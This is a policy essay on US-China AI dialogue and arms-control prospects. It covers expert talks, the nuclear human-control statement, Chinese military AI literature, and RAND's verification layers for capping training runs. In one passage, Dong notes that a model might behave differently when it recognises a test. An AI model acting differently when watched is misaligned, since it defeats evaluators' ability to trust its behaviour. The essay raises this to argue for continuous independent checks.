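- notice of exercises involving AI-enabled systems, followed by an account of the safety lessons
- a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command systems
- a promise not to fake the other side's official communications

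Sun wanted humans involved in nuclear command and in identifying targets for any lethal operation, which would include wartime operations. But Sun would accept supervision by someone able to step in, whereas Kahl's peacetime rule requires a person to approve each use of a weapon. Sun also asked for notice of deployments and reports after operations, which would reveal much more than notice of exercises. Sun would rule out some uses of military AI, and binding arrangements might follow later.

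Kahl was doubtful about verification. The same software can run on military and civilian networks, and a drone that carries it looks much like one that doesn't. Inspections thorough enough to tell the difference might expose military secrets. Kahl therefore favoured steps that would be worth taking even if nobody could check them.

Xiao wrote mostly about politics, blamed American technology restrictions for much of the mistrust, and called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Xiao and Sun, both on the Chinese team, called for "red lines", but Sun meant forbidden uses of AI, while Xiao meant sensitive subjects on which the countries should not try to cooperate.

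Sun sounded more cautious by June 2026. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun advised the two governments to build on existing principles and not rush into substantive military talks, because verification and trust were lacking. Sun considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and saw bringing Britain, France and Russia into the US-Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons as the nearer goal.

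### Did the talks produce the nuclear statement?

Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons seven months after Hass and Kahl published the same principle. At the webinar, Kahl said the group was "proud" that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest, whose foundation had helped pay for the talks, said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". Qi Haotian of Peking University, a member of the Chinese glossary group, later claimed that Track 2 talks on AI had "tangible policy impact", but gave no example.

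The published record shows only that the experts agreed on the principle before their leaders announced it. The principle is not among the agreements that Fu and Allen listed in 2020, but it does appear in April 2024. It could have reached both governments through the summary reports, but no public document appears to show an official taking it from them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives a more conventional explanation, that Xi agreed "after a year of grinding diplomacy".

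Both accounts could be true. The talks may have reassured American diplomats that the Chinese side would accept the sentence, though officials could easily have thought of such an obvious proposal on their own. Forrest's version is the least convincing, because the experts announced their agreement four months before the glossaries came out, and neither glossary has an entry on nuclear launch decisions.

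Even proof that the talks influenced the two governments would tell us little about whether such talks could lead to binding commitments. In a Brookings article, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued that each government already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that they had negotiated only when and how to announce the principle. If so, the episode shows that experts can find a point on which the governments already agree, but not that they can persuade China to accept a limit it would otherwise refuse.

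Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* also credits the dialogue with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' July 2026 podcast *From Geneva*, Hass called that meeting "shambolic" because the diplomats were unprepared and the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. The experts had held at least nine rounds of talks by then, but these did not prevent the problems Hass described.

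### Interest, trust and proof

R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, told Hass in the podcast that the talks rested on mutual interest rather than trust. Both countries fear an accidental conflict, and neither wants terrorists or criminals to use AI for biological or cyber attacks. Edelman also thought it significant to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving too fast for the government to keep up. Hass described progress over the seven years as "very jagged", with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden advances.

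By September 2026 Xiao had moved closer to this view, arguing that the two countries could cooperate without first resolving their distrust. Xiao suggested emergency contact points between agencies, a regular technical working group and voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations. Xiao also advised both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks, but Washington did not follow this advice in November.

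Within weeks of Xiao's article, Trump and Xi announced the incident channel. Negotiators may already have been working on the idea, so the similarity is not evidence that the article influenced them. Chinese participants had thought about how such a channel might work. In the June collection, Qi proposed using it only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real and whether it was spreading, leaving blame for later. Each side would quickly send a few facts, such as the time, the sector affected and how confident it was about the source. This design is more modest than the one in the state-linked commentary before the November round, which called for some consequence for failing to report.

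In August, Dong Ting, another CISS fellow, had gone further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), arguing that it was a mistake to rebuild trust before cooperating, because Cold War arms control had relied on verification. Developers could keep tamper-evident records of what a model did, and cryptography could prove facts about it to outsiders without exposing its inner workings. Dong acknowledged that a model might behave differently when it recognised a test, so checks would have to be continuous and independent.

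The argument is striking from a Chinese scholar because the checks would presumably apply to Chinese models too. But Dong addressed it to scientists and did not ask Beijing to open anything to inspection. In the same article, Dong accused the United States of using the language of safety to protect its own companies.

### Negotiation or exchange of notes?

American experts disagree about what official talks should be for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants them to lead to safety agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest constraints on American capabilities. McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks and tighten them separately.

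MacCarthy and Schonander quote this proposal but reject it because it treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. They follow the parallel approach of Sheehan at the Carnegie Endowment and want government experts to share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, without bargaining. They don't think the countries should aim for a treaty or even shared norms, and would leave red lines and limits on releases until the countries had built some confidence. They also think the analyst Paul Triolo's proposal for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too ambitious for the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to the incident channel, which resembles Triolo's mechanism but has no red lines.

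R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also favours talks without a signed agreement, but mainly because parties might cheat. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a warning that one party can leave an agreement and build what it likes while the others remain constrained. It argues that AI agreements are difficult to verify and that breaking them carries little penalty.

McGuire's approach has the advantage of testing whether China would accept a limit. MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange of notes could go on for years without answering that question. But Beijing would probably see an offer to constrain Chinese AI, made while Washington tightened chip controls, as another form of containment. A refusal might then reflect China's objection to the offer more than its view of AI safety.

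China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that most speakers at a Brookings discussion on 6 October 2026 preferred to start small. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents before setting detailed disclosure rules. Asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said "the short answer is no". He thought the countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations. Chan also stressed that official talks matter because they show approval from the top in China, which Track 2 talks cannot provide.

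### Do the Chinese participants speak for themselves?

The Chinese participants may simply repeat their government's positions, which would weaken all this evidence. Several ministries, including the foreign ministry, commission research from CISS. Its 2024 glossary group included two professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. The definition of unacceptable weapons comes from a government paper, and the definition of loss of control draws on the official AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0.

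They do not always repeat the official line, though. Xiao criticised Beijing for publishing no clear agenda for the 2026 talks and so letting the United States set most of it. Lu and other Chinese experts disagree about AGI, and Dong rejected Xiao's earlier recommendation on whether trust or cooperation should come first. Qi noted that China says it does not seek an AI arms race, but added that neither country is willing to appear weak and both want to use AI to change the military balance in their favour. In an article for Tsinghua CISS, Dong treated China's "global public good" description of AI safety as one of several national narratives, alongside the American emphasis on existential risk.

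These departures are fairly mild, and none challenges Xi or a core policy, but they make it unlikely that the participants are only repeating official positions. Official positions would also be useful evidence, because an American negotiator needs to know what Beijing will say. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular remark is a personal opinion, a government position or an idea that officials want to try out.

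China's decisions are better evidence of its intentions than the participants' tone. According to China-US Focus, a website on US-China relations, China has declined to sign the American-written Political Declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 other governments support. The declaration calls for lawful use and safeguards against accidents, much as the Chinese experts had done since 2020. China may have declined mainly because the United States wrote the declaration, but a prediction that it would sign, based on the experts' agreement, would still have been wrong.

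## CSET and RAND: reading Chinese technical writing, and designing agreements that need little trust

Chinese defence experts also write for one another, in journals that few foreigners read. They have less reason to make China sound agreeable there than when they speak to American visitors. CSET has studied this literature closely. RAND's researchers have instead worked mostly on how to design an agreement that would hold even if nobody knew what the Chinese government intended.

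### What Chinese military experts tell one another

For the CSET report *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 on AI and the future of war. He concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to building or using military AI. Officers and researchers from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote 20 of them, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. More than three-quarters appeared in journals managed by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

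Most of the authors thought China was behind the United States. They also had little trust in the technology itself, because they found neural networks hard to explain and easy to fool with doctored inputs. Researchers at a naval academy admitted that some military data exists only on paper. Others pointed out that China has not fought a war in more than four decades and so has little combat data for training intelligent weapons.

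Many of these complaints are about weapons that might not work. The usual remedy for an unreliable weapon is more research, and the authors asked for better data, more sensors and methods that can learn from small samples.

A negotiator can do more with their fears about escalation, because a weapon that turns a crisis into a war by mistake endangers both sides. Most of the authors Bresnick cited thought that emerging technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control. One article warned about using poorly understood algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. It appeared well before the two presidents' statement in Lima, and that timing fits MacCarthy and Schonander's view that China already had its own reasons to keep humans in control.

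Even so, the authors generally wanted China to build these weapons, which they saw as its best chance of winning a future war. Bresnick found at least one explicit call for caution in applying military AI. He studied obstacles to adoption, so his findings don't directly address binding commitments.

### Doubts about large language models

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined civilian science in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, using Chinese research, public statements and government planning documents. They found that many senior Chinese scientists thought it unwise to rely on large generative models as the only route to human-level AI. Lu Chuanying expressed a similar doubt at the Brookings webinar that month.

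The scientists were criticising a method, and Hannas and colleagues described a country pursuing several routes to the same goal, partly for practical reasons. That looks more like ambition than caution. The report dates from the same month as the webinar, so opinion may have shifted since.

Hannas and colleagues were writing about research strategy, but their finding also matters for designing a treaty. A limit on very large training runs would mainly restrain the approach that American companies favour. If China's other approaches need less computing power, the limit would not restrict them. That might make it easier for Beijing to accept, but it would also give Washington less reason to want it.

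### From a journal to a decision

Sheehan can trace an expert's idea to a finished regulation. Bresnick could not do the same for military AI, because the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would use AI in war, and he made no claim about how much influence the writers he studied had. Some of them had no access to sensitive programmes, and those who did may not have been free to write about them.

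Censorship also makes the Chinese writing harder to interpret. Openly criticising the PLA can harm a career, so Bresnick treated recommendations for future work as evidence of present weaknesses. This inference is reasonable, but an author can recommend better sensors without thinking the existing ones are bad. Authors may also exaggerate weaknesses. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance, for example, described the poor quality of Chinese sensors and then called for government funding for the companies that make them. The sample ends in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, so it provides almost no evidence of how these experts see today's models.

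China's conduct is a further reason to doubt that its leaders fully share the experts' fear of "rapid, uncontrollable" escalation. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* summarises an article in which Bresnick compared that fear with China's behaviour under Xi. China has taken more military risks at sea, in the air and in space, and has been reluctant to manage the resulting crises with the United States. Leaders who fully shared the experts' fear would presumably have been keener to manage those crises.

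RAND's *Understanding China's National Security Decisionmaking* (Burdette, Mei and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to consider what Chinese decision-makers are likely to know, how they will interpret it, and who makes which decisions. The Chinese journals CSET studies help show what decision-makers might know, though senior officials may never have seen the warnings published there. The journals are good evidence that well-informed people in China understand the dangers of military AI, but weak evidence that the government would accept limits on it.

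### Can the United States share safety without sharing capability?

American officials have to decide what to discuss with Beijing even if they cannot determine what it wants. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a January 2025 commentary, cites as a precedent permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because a safer Soviet arsenal also made Americans safer. Earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped, while the lack of such contact impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. The commentary therefore favours meeting Chinese experts now, even without an ambitious goal.

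But work on AI safety often makes AI more capable. Sheehan made this point about tests for dangerous abilities, but it applies to other techniques too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which especially help developers who cannot buy the best chips.

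A safety technique that works could also do harm by encouraging its recipient to take more risks. American officials withheld the nuclear control devices from Pakistan partly because they feared that greater control over its weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness. Similarly, a technique that made an AI system somewhat safer might encourage the PLA to deploy the system while it was still unreliable.

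RAND partly accepted the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but replied that even a few months' lead could matter if progress sped up. It preferred to discuss risk-management procedures, the definition of red lines and incident reporting. The Americans might learn something about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required it in some form.

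IAPS similarly worried that unofficial talks might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that the danger varies by area of research. It proposes judging each area by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm.

RAND's preference is prudent, but it would allow few of the detailed technical questions that Sheehan hopes to use to test the Chinese side's understanding. Bessent's plan to exchange "best practices" for testing models could fit RAND's preference or conflict with it, depending on whether the two governments describe how they organise tests or hand over the tests themselves.

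The commentary does not discuss binding commitments. A later RAND paper, summarised in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), treats cooperation as a contingency to prepare for. The paper assumes that keeping the option open serves American interests, and suggests how to do so. The summary contains no forecast that China would agree to anything.

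### Checking a limit on training runs

RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) compares the contest over advanced AI to the prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each have a reason to betray the other, although both would do better if neither did.

How good verification must be to remove that reason depends on what a country could gain and lose by cheating. Suppose a country gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if caught, and the chance of being caught is *p*. The country loses on average by cheating if *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is three times the loss, inspectors must catch more than 75% of violations. If it is nineteen times the loss, they must catch more than 95%. Both governments think AI might decide their rivalry, so an agreement to limit AI would need very good checks or very heavy penalties.

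*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of such checks. This RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only activities that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months.

Imagine a treaty that forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). China would declare its large computing clusters and what it had used them for. Applied to this case, the method of Baker and colleagues would require an inspector to establish that:

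- the declared training runs took place as China described them
- each was within the limit
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work
- China had no large undeclared clusters

To check the first point, the inspector could re-run random segments of the training on a trusted computer and compare the results. The inspector could then calculate the second from the model's design and the amount of training data.

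The third works like an audit. Suppose a declared cluster has 40,000 chips, each able to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days it could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If China declared one run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations and no other work, the chips should have been idle for more than half of that time. If power meters showed them working throughout, about 7 × 10²⁵ operations would be unexplained. Together with the declared run, those operations would exceed the limit.

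Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Runs that differ from the declared ones, because the chips keep signed records of their work | Skilled attackers can probably defeat the features in current chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
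| Power meters and similar sensors, with partial re-runs | More computing than the declared work requires | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about, including secret sites | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Findings are hard for third parties to confirm |

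A government that wanted to cheat would choose the violation least likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 95% chance of exposing a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, it would build the data centre, and the real chance of detection would be about 30%. Extra detection methods therefore help most with finding secret data centres. Three independent methods that each had a 50% chance of finding the site would together have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³). The figure would be lower if the same concealment could defeat all three.

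Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but most of the technology is unfinished. They expect that a determined government could get around the first three layers until much more research is done. Chip security has a discouraging record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

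The limit would also become less effective over time. As chips and algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer chips and fewer operations, which makes violations easier to hide. Baker and colleagues therefore see verification as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defences before the same abilities spread, not as a way to prevent any given capability permanently.

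### What China would have to disclose

China would have to report who owned its large clusters. For each cluster, it would declare the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training code, the data used to train and run the models, and technical records of how heavily the chips had been used. These are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

The inspectors would not normally see China's files. In one arrangement, the United States would supply and guard a small computer cluster, while China controlled the building and everything that left it. The files would go in, and only a short result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", would come out. This is close to the proof without exposure that Dong Ting has called for.

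The search for secret clusters would be more intrusive. Inspectors would track random samples of chips from the factory until they were destroyed, so China would have to open its chip production to scrutiny. A list of data centres could also be used as a list of military targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

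The methods that need the least technology might be the hardest for Beijing to accept. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden training run to an international body, the government could treat the report as revealing a state secret. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but it is hard to imagine the Communist Party agreeing to them. The United States would also face demands, including Chinese-approved monitoring devices in American data centres, and there is no sign that it would agree to those.

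### The problem of consent

Of the six layers, only national intelligence, perhaps with help from satellite images, might work without China's cooperation. Once China had signed an agreement, inspectors could treat a refusal to admit them as a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, but this would not help get China to sign.

Baker and colleagues suggest several inducements, including dialogue, a share in the benefits of AI, and export controls that keep chips in cooperative countries. They also argue that the United States could replace sweeping export bans with checks on how buyers use the chips. This offer might appeal to China most, and Sheehan's objection to trading chips for safety would largely not apply because inspectors could check compliance.

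In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire would use the same chips as a threat. He expected China not to negotiate on AI safety in good faith at the upcoming summit, and thought only "maximum pressure" through export controls, along with a narrow dialogue, would change its calculations.

Neither theory has been tested. On 8 September 2026 Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quoted him but still urged the administration to bring up pacing with China.

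China's position on an agreement might change quickly after a disaster. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to fast and deep cooperation, even between rivals. If a serious AI incident had the same effect, governments would have little time to invent ways to check each other's compliance. This is a good reason to develop those methods now, whatever one thinks of China's intentions, but it is not evidence that China would agree to them.

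Some RAND researchers would ask less of China. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prioritize measures that would avoid strategic disaster regardless of how AI develops, and they do not try to restrict its pace. Much of this strategy would presumably not depend on China's consent.

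The methods of Baker and colleagues also fit poorly with what the two governments have discussed so far. Counting operations can reveal a large training run, but it can't show whether a person approved a missile launch. The software in a single weapon may use too little computing power to be detected, so these checks couldn't verify a limit on many of the systems in the journals Bresnick studied. A power meter also wouldn't show that a company had failed to report an accident through the incident channel. The checks are best suited to a limit on frontier training, which neither government has proposed.
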